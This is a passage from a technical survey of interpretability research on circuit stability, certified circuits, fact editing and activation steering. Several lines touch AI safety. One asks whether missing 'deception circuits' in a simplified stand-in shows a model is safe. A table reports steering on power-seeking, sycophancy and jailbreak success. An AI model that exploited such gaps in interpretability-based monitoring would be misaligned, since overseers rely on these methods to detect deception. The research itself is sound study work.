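The mixed circuit shared 28% of its connections with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the boxes circuit and 2% with neither. All three circuits were the same size, so the mixed circuit contained only 43% of the addition circuit's connections, but it did equally well on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's connections were therefore either unnecessary or replaceable by connections from the boxes circuit.

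Even within one task, a search can combine several mechanisms without the researcher noticing. EAP-IG averages scores over the whole dataset, so if the model uses a different mechanism on a tenth of the prompts, that mechanism's connections get about a tenth of the score they would get on those prompts alone, and many of them may be left out of the circuit.

### Grouping the prompts before the search

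Rai and colleagues propose separating the prompts first and running an ordinary circuit search on each group. Their method, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Score every connection separately for each prompt with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that holds 99% of the total absolute score. This turns the prompt into a long list of ones and zeros.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
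4. Group the prompts with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Find one circuit per group, and test every circuit on held-out prompts of all kinds.

The last step matters because prompts can fall into different groups for reasons unrelated to mechanism. If the model uses different mechanisms for two groups, each group's circuit should work on that group's prompts and fail on the other's. As a control, the study randomly split the same prompts into the same number of groups.

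On a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences in GPT-2, the method produced seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. Circuits from the sequence groups scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and circuits from the IOI groups scored near zero on almost all repeated sequences. Random groups gave circuits that worked on both tasks.

Within a task, the results were weaker. In the seven pairs of variants with no transfer in either direction, clustering placed 87–100% of prompts in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. But the circuits showed a clear boundary between the groups in only four of these pairs, and random splits also showed a boundary in two pairs. In the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random splitting.

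An automatic criterion for setting the number of groups also produced too many within a task, so Rai and colleagues set it to the number of variants they had mixed. An analyst with an unlabelled dataset would not know that number. The researchers present the groups as hypotheses for further testing, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

### Prompts that should defeat the IOI circuit

Earlier work on the IOI circuit found more reuse. Kevin Wang and colleagues used prompts from 15 templates to map the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). According to them, GPT-2 small identifies the names in the sentence, removes the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

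*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) introduces prompts on which this procedure should fail. One version adds "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to" in the usual prompt, so both names occur twice and discarding repeated names leaves no answer. In a second version, "Mary" occurs three times, so a procedure that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John".

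The table gives the logit difference in favour of the right name. Faithfulness here is the circuit's value divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness | Extended circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

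The full model performed worse on the new prompts, but the original circuit's performance hardly dropped. This is an artefact of how the circuit was tested. Only "John" is repeated in the original prompts, so the circuit's only path into the heads that detect repeated names starts at the second "John". The test ablates every other path, including those from the repeated "Mary" in the new prompts. The remaining heads therefore receive a repetition signal only for "John" and suppress that name, which gives the correct answer. In the full model, head 6 of layer 8 attends about equally to the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject.

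They then repeated the original search on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections. For each extra "Mary", the circuit also needed 10 more connections from that word to the heads that detect repetition. With these added, the circuit did slightly worse than the model, whereas without them it had done much better.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 reuses the heads, but weaker evidence that the extended circuit is complete, because researchers searched for heads in roles they already knew, and over a fifth of the logit difference remains unexplained. Word order seems to be part of the explanation. Both the model and the circuit did better when "Mary" came first, and head 2 of layer 2 attends mainly to whichever name appears first. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoder features and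 also found subtle differences between the circuits for the two orders.

The artefact shows a weakness in the transfer counts above. Rai and colleagues record a failure only when the transferred circuit scores lower than the variant's own circuit. By that rule, the original IOI circuit would transfer successfully to prompts with three mentions of "Mary", since 2.59 is well above 0.79. This artefact cannot arise in their circuits, which do not distinguish token positions, but any circuit that scores higher than the model still counts as a success. Some of the 43 two-way transfers may therefore be less faithful than the count suggests.

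### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A circuit or a subspace is a simplified version of the network, so it can match the original on familiar inputs but behave differently on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two-layer transformers that predicted closing brackets in strings such as "[ ]". The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

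Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys that determine attention in the second layer by keeping only the few directions in which these vectors varied most over 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. An analyst who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

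A simplified model can also do better than the original on new inputs. In another simplification, which uses no training data, each position attended only to its highest-scoring earlier position. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%.

The gaps also appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java functions and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They were wider for predictions that depend on one feature in a precise way, such as matching a bracket, than for predictions supported by several nearby clues. If the same holds for circuits, they may carry over worst on tasks with exact rules, which researchers favour because they are easy to score.

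These experiments simplified attention heads and did not search for circuits, so they are indirect evidence about mediator sets. Whether a simplified stand-in has the same mechanisms as the original is still an open problem, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety. The survey raises the question of whether researchers can conclude that the original is safe if they find no "deception circuits" in the stand-in.

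### Mediation on new facts by the wrong subspace

A subspace can keep its effect on new inputs without representing the variable the analyst intended. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts something a model knows. One prompt contains the sentence "The grass is definitely purple", and the other contains an unverified rumour that the grass is purple. Both end by asking for the colour of grass. The cause is how authoritatively the claim is stated, and the outcome is how often the model answers "purple" rather than "green".

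Shih and colleagues computed one direction at each of eight layers, using prompts in which the claim was true, by subtracting the average activation under low authority from the average under high authority. For false claims, they then swapped the activations' values along these directions between the two prompts of each pair. The swap closed 68% of the gap between high and low authority in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Swapping along random directions closed almost none of it.

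The 68% is the sum of two changes, a rise for the low-authority prompts and a fall for the high-authority ones. If the directions carried the whole effect, the two kinds of prompt would swap outcomes and the sum would be 200%. Each exchange in Qwen therefore moved the outcome, on average, by about a third of the gap between the two kinds of prompt.

Next, they added more directions, which they fitted on 36 subjects (such as grass) and tested on 24 others. The table shows the average of the two changes as a share of the gap, so a value of 1 would be the whole effect.

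| Dimensions per layer | Share of the effect on new subjects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.326 |
| 2 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.836 |

The larger subspaces did no better than many of the controls they were compared with, although they look like better mediators by the usual standard of testing on new data. Shih and colleagues built 99 control subspaces after shuffling the labels for high and low authority. With two dimensions, all 99 did at least as well as the real subspace, and with four dimensions, 66 did. The real two-dimensional subspace also failed to beat a second control, which kept the first direction and mixed the added ones at random.

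This is likely because copying more of an activation brings the patched run closer to the other run, whatever the dimensions represent. In the limit, patching a whole layer at every position reproduces the total effect. Researchers therefore need to compare a rising effect on new inputs with the effect of patching equally large subspaces that should not carry the variable.

The single directions had outperformed their controls, but they transferred poorly to similar prompts that Shih and colleagues wrote about what objects are made of. Directions from the colour task closed only 9% of the gap on materials, compared with 57% for directions fitted on materials. In the reverse test, directions from the materials task closed 21% of the gap on colour, compared with 74% for directions fitted on colour. The values along the directions transferred better. Inserting values from colour prompts along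 the material directions closed 68% of the gap, but only 8% when the values did not match the intended authority. The signal for "high authority" seems usable in both tasks, but the model largely encodes it in different directions.

In a third pair of tasks, about states and countries, a direction from one task distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in the other. Yet patching it at any single layer changed the outcome by at most 0.038. Patching one layer is a weaker intervention than the eight-layer exchange, so this result does not rule out an effect spread across several layers.

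Classifiers trained on whole attention heads may transfer to new data more reliably than those trained on single neurons. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used ablation to find between one and nine heads per model that help copy a domain name or IP address from a prompt. They trained simple classifiers on these heads' outputs to detect such prompts. On records from an independent source, the classifiers scored at least 0.971 in all five models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used only the best single neuron scored below chance in three of the five. However, classifying a head's output does not test its effect on the model's answer, so the result does not show that the heads still mediate the answer on the new records.

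### Training again from a new random start

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can learn different attention heads if they start from different random weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how much the heads differ in 26 configurations, from two-layer models to GPT-2 small. They trained each smaller configuration 50 times and each version of GPT-2 small five times.

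Their measure compares attention patterns, the tables of weights that show how much each token attends to each earlier one. To score a head in one model, they take these steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between its pattern and that of every head in the same layer of a second model, averaged over 100 prompts.
2. Keep the highest of these values, the best match.
3. Repeat for every other trained copy and average the best matches.

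A head whose best matches in two other models are 0.9 and 0.7 has a stability of 0.8.

The middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the models with eight and twelve layers, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The induction and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small are in that range. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers, and stability was lower with longer prompts.

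Training with AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, gave more stable attention heads than training with the older Adam algorithm in the models with eight and twelve layers, with almost no change in predictive performance. Some of the instability therefore depends on the training method, not on the task.

The size of the dip in the middle layers is less certain. Several heads can match the same partner, and Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours more. A head that resembles many others has more chances of a good match, which would raise the scores in those layers. Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it, but they measured it with a different similarity index, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

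Similar attention patterns do not guarantee similar effects, because a head can attend to the same words in two models and pass on different information. The study measured how removing individual heads affected general predictive performance. Unstable heads tended to matter relatively more in later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy. The study did not test whether the mediators of a particular behaviour recur.

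Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, did measure mediated effects across random starts, on a much narrower task. They trained a transformer with 48 layers of eight heads to add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers modulo 97. For each head, they patched in its output from another problem and measured how far the logits moved towards that problem's answer. This shift is the head's natural indirect effect on a logit difference.

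Over five training runs, the scores of the top five heads had standard deviations below 0.05. The paper says that "these specific heads (or their architectural equivalents)" consistently emerge, but it is unclear how heads were matched across runs. If "top five" means the five strongest heads in each run, the result shows only that every run produces a few heads of similar strength, wherever they are. This is a weaker finding than heads with the same role appearing in every run, and much weaker than the same heads appearing each time.

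The study also tracked the effects during training. After 1,000 steps, when the model had memorised its training problems but could not solve new ones, heads with strong effects were spread across all layers. After 100,000 steps, when it could solve new ones, they were concentrated in the first and last thirds of the network, and bypassing the heads in layers 16 to 31 barely changed accuracy. Mediators found at 1,000 steps would therefore have reflected a different solution from the one the model used at 100,000 steps.

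### Later in training and at other sizes

The heads that a language model uses for a task also change during training, even after the model has learned the task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied this in the Pythia models, which come with 154 versions saved during training. It used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI, Greater-than, subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each circuit was the smallest found that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

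In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names to the output after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 was the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12", but it stopped doing this near the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 started. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady during these changes.

To test whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out the three steps of the IOI circuit at the end of training: detecting the repeated name, steering the name movers away from it, and copying the right name. At each saved version, they identified the heads that currently filled each role and used path patching to compute

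(effect of ablating the heads in the role) / (effect of ablating every head that could affect the same step).

The ratio was generally above 50% for all three steps, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It stayed stable even as individual heads stopped performing their functions.

This is the best evidence that a role can persist when a different head takes it over. The test is biased, though, because Tigges and colleagues started from the final algorithm and looked for the same steps earlier in training. With a ratio of 50%, other heads could also contribute to the step in some other way. The tasks are simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder ones could allow more varied solutions.

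The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, with some differences. Pythia-160M did not use the duplicate-token heads that the larger models used. Circuits in larger models had more units, and which units they contained usually fluctuated less during training. The circuit for gendered pronouns, however, still changed considerably late in training. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) had earlier found all the parts of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, with minor differences.

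Attention heads that play the same role can mediate opposite effects in different model families. In GPT-2 small, the heads that suppress repeated predictions make the correct name less likely in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In the Pythia models they help, because both names are already likely when these heads act, and they suppress the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong one.

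Longer training does not necessarily make circuits more similar across prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied its measure of how often units recur across prompts to OLMo-2-1B throughout training. Recurrence peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. But the model's accuracy was close to chance for most of the run, so many of those early circuits were not part of a working solution.

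## Can a search be made to return only stable mediators?

Researchers can filter out inconsistently selected units by running a search on many altered versions of the dataset and keeping only the units it selects nearly every time. One such method, Certified Circuits, comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee is narrower than it first appears. Filtering can also discard real mediators that substitute for one another.

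### Stability selection

The idea comes from statistics. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, wanted to find a few relevant variables among thousands, such as the genes that affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium produces. Their procedure can use any selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the data.
2. Run the selection method and record which variables it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
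4. Keep every variable that the method selects in at least a share t of the runs.

They report that the results vary little for t between 0.6 and 0.9. In one test with 4,088 genes, they shuffled the values of all but six. The lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, separated only three of the six from the shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four stood out, and also randomising the penalty on each gene made all six stand out.

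They also proved a limit on errors. If the method selects q of N candidates per run on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2t − 1) · N).

With t = 0.9, a search that selects 161 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections per run would return at most one false connection on average. The proof assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, so that each is equally likely to be selected. Exchangeability is implausible for connections in a network, because some have much noisier scores than others.

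Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by also running the method on the other half of the data each time. Their limit applies to variables that the method rarely selects, whether or not they are relevant. For example, if a method selects 50 of 1,000 variables and t = 0.6, the procedure returns on average at most a quarter as many variables with below-average selection probability as a single run on half the data. This limit suits networks better because it is often unclear which units count as irrelevant. But stability selection removes only a search's random errors, so a mistake that the search makes on every subsample stays in the result.

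*CIRCUS* applies the same idea to analysis settings instead of data, and keeps the connections that survive every setting. Each setting has to be strict in one respect and loose in another, because otherwise the result is just the circuit from the strictest setting. On 20 factual prompts, patching the circuit's units from another prompt moved the output towards that prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for the same number of units with similar influence. However, in an analysis with three settings, the method excluded connections that survived only two of them and carried 45% of the total influence.

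### How Certified Circuits works

Anani and colleagues combine this kind of voting with a technique from computer security:

1. Delete each example in the dataset with probability p.
2. Run the search on the remaining examples and record which units it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each unit.
4. Certify a unit *in* if its selection probability is above a threshold t, and *out* if its probability of being left out is above t. Otherwise, *abstain*.

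The final circuit contains only the units certified for inclusion. Because 1,000 runs give only an estimate of each probability, step 4 uses a statistical test. The test is corrected for the number of units, so the chance of any wrong certification is at most 0.1%.

According to their theorem, the decision on every certified unit stays the same for any dataset within r edits of the original. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one example, and

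r = ⌊log(1.5 − t) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With t = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17, so r = 1. With p = 0.9, it is 5.67, so r = 5.

The formula comes from Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, who used random deletion to make malware detectors robust to edits of a program's code. Deletion alone also covers insertions and replacements. Suppose that two datasets differ by r edits. With a probability of at least pʳ, step 1 deletes every example in which they differ, and the same examples remain in both. The edits can therefore change a unit's selection probability by at most 1 − pʳ. A unit that starts above t stays above one half if

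t − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2,

which rearranges to the formula for r. With p = 0.6, one edit can lower a probability of 0.95 to 0.55 at worst.

The proof therefore establishes less than the theorem states. It shows that most runs would still select a certified unit after the edit, but not that the unit would be certified again. A unit with a probability of 0.96 could fall to 0.56, and a new analysis with t = 0.95 would abstain and leave it out of the certified circuit. By this argument, guaranteeing a probability above 0.95 after one edit would require a starting probability of 1.35, which is impossible. So the certified circuit could change after a single edit, although no unit would switch from certified in to certified out.

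A larger radius also leaves the search with fewer examples. With 50 images, an average of 20 remain at p = 0.6 and five at p = 0.9. Some of the language experiments used 100 prompts and p = 0.99, which gives a radius of up to 59 but leaves one prompt on average. About 37% of these samples are empty, so the result also depends on how the software handles them.

### Results

The main experiments used ResNet-101, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The units were 3,840 feature channels, each detecting one pattern anywhere in the image. For each of 100 classes, the search scored the channels by their relevance to the class and kept the top share in each layer. The experiments on GPT-2 small used EAP-IG to search over connections instead. The table gives accuracy with only the circuit active, and circuit size as a share of all units.

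| Test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Ordinary size | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses, settings and weather | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 40% | 27% |
| IOI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% | 13% |
| Greater-than | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4% | 1% |

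On ImageNet, certification raised accuracy while using about half the units. On IOI, it kept accuracy the same with 58% fewer connections. Certified circuits also did better than circuits chosen by simple majority over the same 1,000 runs, so the high threshold improved the circuits beyond what averaging achieved. For the class "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces, while many of the channels left out by abstention responded to hands and wrists.

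The gains depend heavily on how the search scores channels. With two other scoring methods, certification raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.02. In a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed in accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

Certification took about 2.4 times as long as a single search, because the relevance search scores each image separately and can reuse those scores in every run. Without reusing scores, it took about 1,000 times as long. A search such as ACDC, in which each test depends on earlier removals, could not reuse them.

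Anani and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds. Even for the ten least stable classes, any two of the resulting circuits had a Jaccard index above 0.95. Such close agreement is expected, because every repetition used the same images and a selection frequency from 1,000 runs has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The result is not comparable with the much lower overlap that Méloux and colleagues found under the bootstrap, which changes the data.

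### What the certificate and the accuracy scores leave open

A radius of 1 is small even by the standards of ordinary resampling. A bootstrap sample of 50 images leaves out about 18 of them on average, far more than the certificate covers. A distribution shift can replace every example. The good results on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV are therefore experimental findings that the theorem does not predict. (The guarantees of Hadad and colleagues address a different question, whether a fixed circuit stays faithful when its inputs change.)

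The accuracies are also biased upward. Each is the highest across all the circuit sizes tried, so an analyst who had to choose a size in advance might get a lower one. For ImageNet, the circuit was found and tested on the same 50 images per class. Both problems also affect the ordinary circuits, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison.

It is less clear what these circuits explain, since they outperform the model they come from. The full model recognises 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 1.00 on crocodiles. Results on ImageNet-O suggest that this is a real problem. They describe its images as showing objects from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so no class label is right. Yet the certified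 circuits scored 0.98 and the full model 0.81, which seems to mean that the circuits assigned more of these images to the wrong class.

Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how often it produces false positives. Until then, a high score is only evidence that the selected channels can support the right answer. It does not explain why the full model gets 93% of the ImageNet-A photographs wrong, because the circuit leaves out whatever causes those errors.

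### Stable selection can drop interchangeable mediators

When several variables carry nearly the same information, the lasso tends to select one of them at random in each run (Faletto and Bien, 2022, *Cluster Stability Selection*). If there are ten, each one's selection frequency tends towards 10%, and stability selection may drop them all. In the paper's simulation with ten such variables, each was selected less often than many weaker variables, although any one of the ten would have predicted the outcome better.

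The same can happen in a network. Suppose that either head A or head B is enough to produce a behaviour, and a search for the smallest circuit returns A on half the subsamples and B on the other half. Each head has a selection probability of 0.5, so certification abstains on both, and the resulting circuit, which contains neither, fails. The risk is greatest for searches such as ACDC that stop once they have found one sufficient unit. In the word-copying experiments described earlier, most of ACDC's connections in the largest model were missing from at least one draw, so a strict stability filter would have removed most of each circuit, even though the circuits could substitute for one another.

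Faletto and Bien's remedy is to count how often the method selects at least one member of a group. In the example, that frequency is 1 for the group of A and B. This requires knowing the groups in advance, a limitation that *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) also points out. In a network, two units with the same activity can have different effects, so an analyst would have to patch or ablate them together to identify a group.

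### Filtering connections by sign

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, give the details of the sign filter from the benchmark competition. Across ten samples, 9.1% of connections changed sign for IOI in GPT-2 small, and 6.5% for colour questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Their filter scores every connection on ten bootstrap datasets and keeps it if the interval

mean score ± 1.96 · (standard deviation of the ten scores) / √10

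lies entirely on one side of a threshold. This test is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation across bootstrap datasets already estimates the uncertainty of the average effect, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval too narrow for that purpose. If the threshold is zero, a connection can pass even though its sign changes in about a quarter of resamples.

On validation data, the filter improved the circuit performance ratio in all six combinations of model and task. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the ratio rose from 2.93 to 3.19. But in four of the six, the filter made the circuits match the full model less closely. For IOI in Qwen, the circuit-model distance rose from 0.025 to 0.285, where 0 is a perfect match. So Nikankin and colleagues left the filter out of the version they chose for that measure, and instead guaranteed a minimum share of connections with positive effects. The low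 distances that Arad and colleagues reported for this team may therefore come more from the team's other changes than from removing unstable connections.

### Penalising variance and reporting several circuits

Méloux and colleagues suggest penalising connections whose effects vary a lot across the dataset, though they have not tested this. One could, for example, rank units by their mean effect minus half its standard deviation. A unit with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 would score 0, and a steadier unit with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.08 would score 0.76.

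Such a penalty could remove a unit that the model uses only for passive sentences, even if its effect on those sentences is large and constant. Grouping the prompts first would reduce this risk. Some of the variation also comes from the gradient estimates, so the penalty might fall on connections just because their effects are hard to estimate. Better estimates, such as those from the conductance method of Wu, Tonin and Cevher, would reduce this source of variation.

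Méloux and colleagues propose reporting a distribution over circuits instead of a single circuit. They suggest using the circuits found on bootstrap datasets as a first approximation of that distribution. In GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any of their circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

Such a report could preserve interchangeable mediators if it lists whole circuits. If half the circuits contain head A and the other half contain head B instead, a reader can see that the two may replace each other. Listing each head's frequency separately would give 0.5 for both, the same result as if half the circuits contained both heads and the rest contained neither.

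A distribution of this kind describes how the search's results vary, but it doesn't measure how likely each circuit is to be right. For example, the subject-verb agreement circuits in Llama 3.2 1B overlapped substantially across bootstrap resamples but usually failed to match the model's predictions.

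## Are the strongest mediators the best places to intervene?

The strongest mediators are only sometimes the best places to intervene. Ranking attention heads by indirect effect helps researchers choose where to apply simple steering methods, but tracing where a model recalls a fact does little to help them choose which layer to edit. Both findings rest on the same test. If a unit carries a behaviour, changing the unit should change that behaviour, including on new inputs, and should leave other behaviours alone.

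### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing partly to decide where to apply ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP weight matrix so that a subject triggers a new answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing really identifies the best layer. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they traced its recall through the MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. The rewrite score is

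(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5.

Edits at a layer generally did not work better for facts with a stronger tracing effect there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

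ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also explained little when they used editing methods whose success varied more. They tried four methods on five problems, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most for fine-tuning on a problem designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to restore the right answer after noise was added to the subject. The main result also held when they scored edits on paraphrased prompts or by whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same.

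They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. Many layers could then store a fact, even if only some of them do. They find this puzzling because swapping layers badly damages a transformer, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream. Tracing did provide one useful hint about editing, because ROME works better on average at the subject's last token, where tracing finds the largest MLP effects.

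Later results depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words over several steps. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where editing worked over a much broader range of layers. In models that process speech, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits were more successful and more specific at layers and word positions with larger average indirect effects. These comparisons use averages over many facts, so they can hold even if tracing a particular fact does not show where to edit it.

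Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the peak for the Eiffel Tower being in Paris was at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so a failed edit could mean that the tracing was wrong or that the storage site is a poor place to edit. *LACUNA* (2026) offers a way to separate these explanations, using test models in which researchers choose the storage location before training on the facts.

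### Steering heads with large indirect effects

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. In Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, the outcome is a whole response rather than one token. One pair of prompts asks "What is time?" and requests an answer in prose or in verse. The method, Generative Causal Mediation, has four steps:

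1. Generate a response to each prompt.
2. Run the prose prompt with one attention head patched from the verse prompt.
3. Subtract the log-probability of the prose response from that of the verse response.
4. Average this score over 50 pairs, rank all heads, and steer the highest-ranked ones together.

A natural indirect effect would also subtract the same difference measured without the patch. This baseline does not vary between heads, so leaving it out does not change their ranking.

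Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared heads ranked by activation patching, attribution patching and knockout (zero ablation). They also tested random heads and heads chosen by probes, which are classifiers trained to tell the two kinds of response apart. A probe measures correlation, so a head can score well even if the model never uses its information. The table shows success rates for difference-in-means steering, which adds a multiple of the average difference between a head's activations on the two kinds of prompt. Each rate is averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the intended behaviour, fluency and relevance.

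| Task and model | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockout | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy, Qwen 14B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Less sycophancy, OLMo 13B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Less sycophancy, SOLAR 10.7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Verse, Qwen 14B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Verse, OLMo 13B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
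| Verse, SOLAR 10.7B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Both kinds of patching beat probes and random heads in every row. Over all tasks and steering methods, including a third task on refusing requests, the averages were 0.40 for each kind of patching, 0.34 for probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for knockout. However, probes did better than patching in Qwen (0.45 against 0.20) and SOLAR (0.33 against 0.13) when the steering replaced a head's activation with a scaled average from verse prompts.

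The ranking matters most when few heads are steered. For verse in Qwen, when at most 5% of heads were steered, the best setting succeeded 80% of the time with heads chosen by activation patching and 20% with random heads. At 6%, one random set reached 98%, close to the 100% reached by steering every head. For sycophancy, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time.

In the sycophancy test, the two prompts ask for criticism of a haiku that the user claims to love or to hate. Steering towards "hate" makes the feedback more critical, but perhaps only because the model responds as if the user disliked the poem, which would still be sycophancy. Success fell to 10–30% on a separate sycophancy dataset, compared with 20–80% for verse on new writing prompts. Both tests on new data used only the best mediation-based rankings, so they do not show whether those rankings still outperformed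 random heads.

### Learning which dimensions to steer

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, learn the location and the intervention together. They start from BiPO, a method that learns a steering vector from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and add a learned mask. The activation **h** at one layer becomes

**h** + α · (**m** ⊙ **v**),

where **v** is the steering direction, α its strength and **m** a list of ones and zeros that switches each dimension on or off.

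| Behaviour | All dimensions | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (score from 1 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.86–2.87 |
| Hallucination (1 to 4) | 3.84 | 3.73–3.77 |
| Wealth-seeking (1 to 4) | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 0% | about 2% |

Doan and colleagues report that the masked versions keep 97–100% of the dense method's effectiveness with 10–30% of the dimensions. Both figures make the result look somewhat better than it is. The first is a ratio of raw scores, which overstates how much of the effect was kept because an unsteered model doesn't score zero. Judging by the scores at weaker settings, the masked versions kept roughly nine-tenths of the change in power-seeking. The second figure is the share of dimensions that training was meant to leave in use. In their ablation study, training left 29–45% in use, and it made almost no difference whether the target was to switch off 70%,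 80% or 90%.

The paper also reports that a mask covering 26.7% of the dimensions contained 94.3% of the activation change one layer later. Much of this is expected, because the residual stream carries an added vector forward in the same dimensions. The result doesn't show that those dimensions normally carry the behaviour. Steering with a random mask of the same size would be a better control, but the paper doesn't report one. The experiments do show that steering with well under half of a layer's dimensions can succeed on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts.

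### A good enough edit can work almost anywhere

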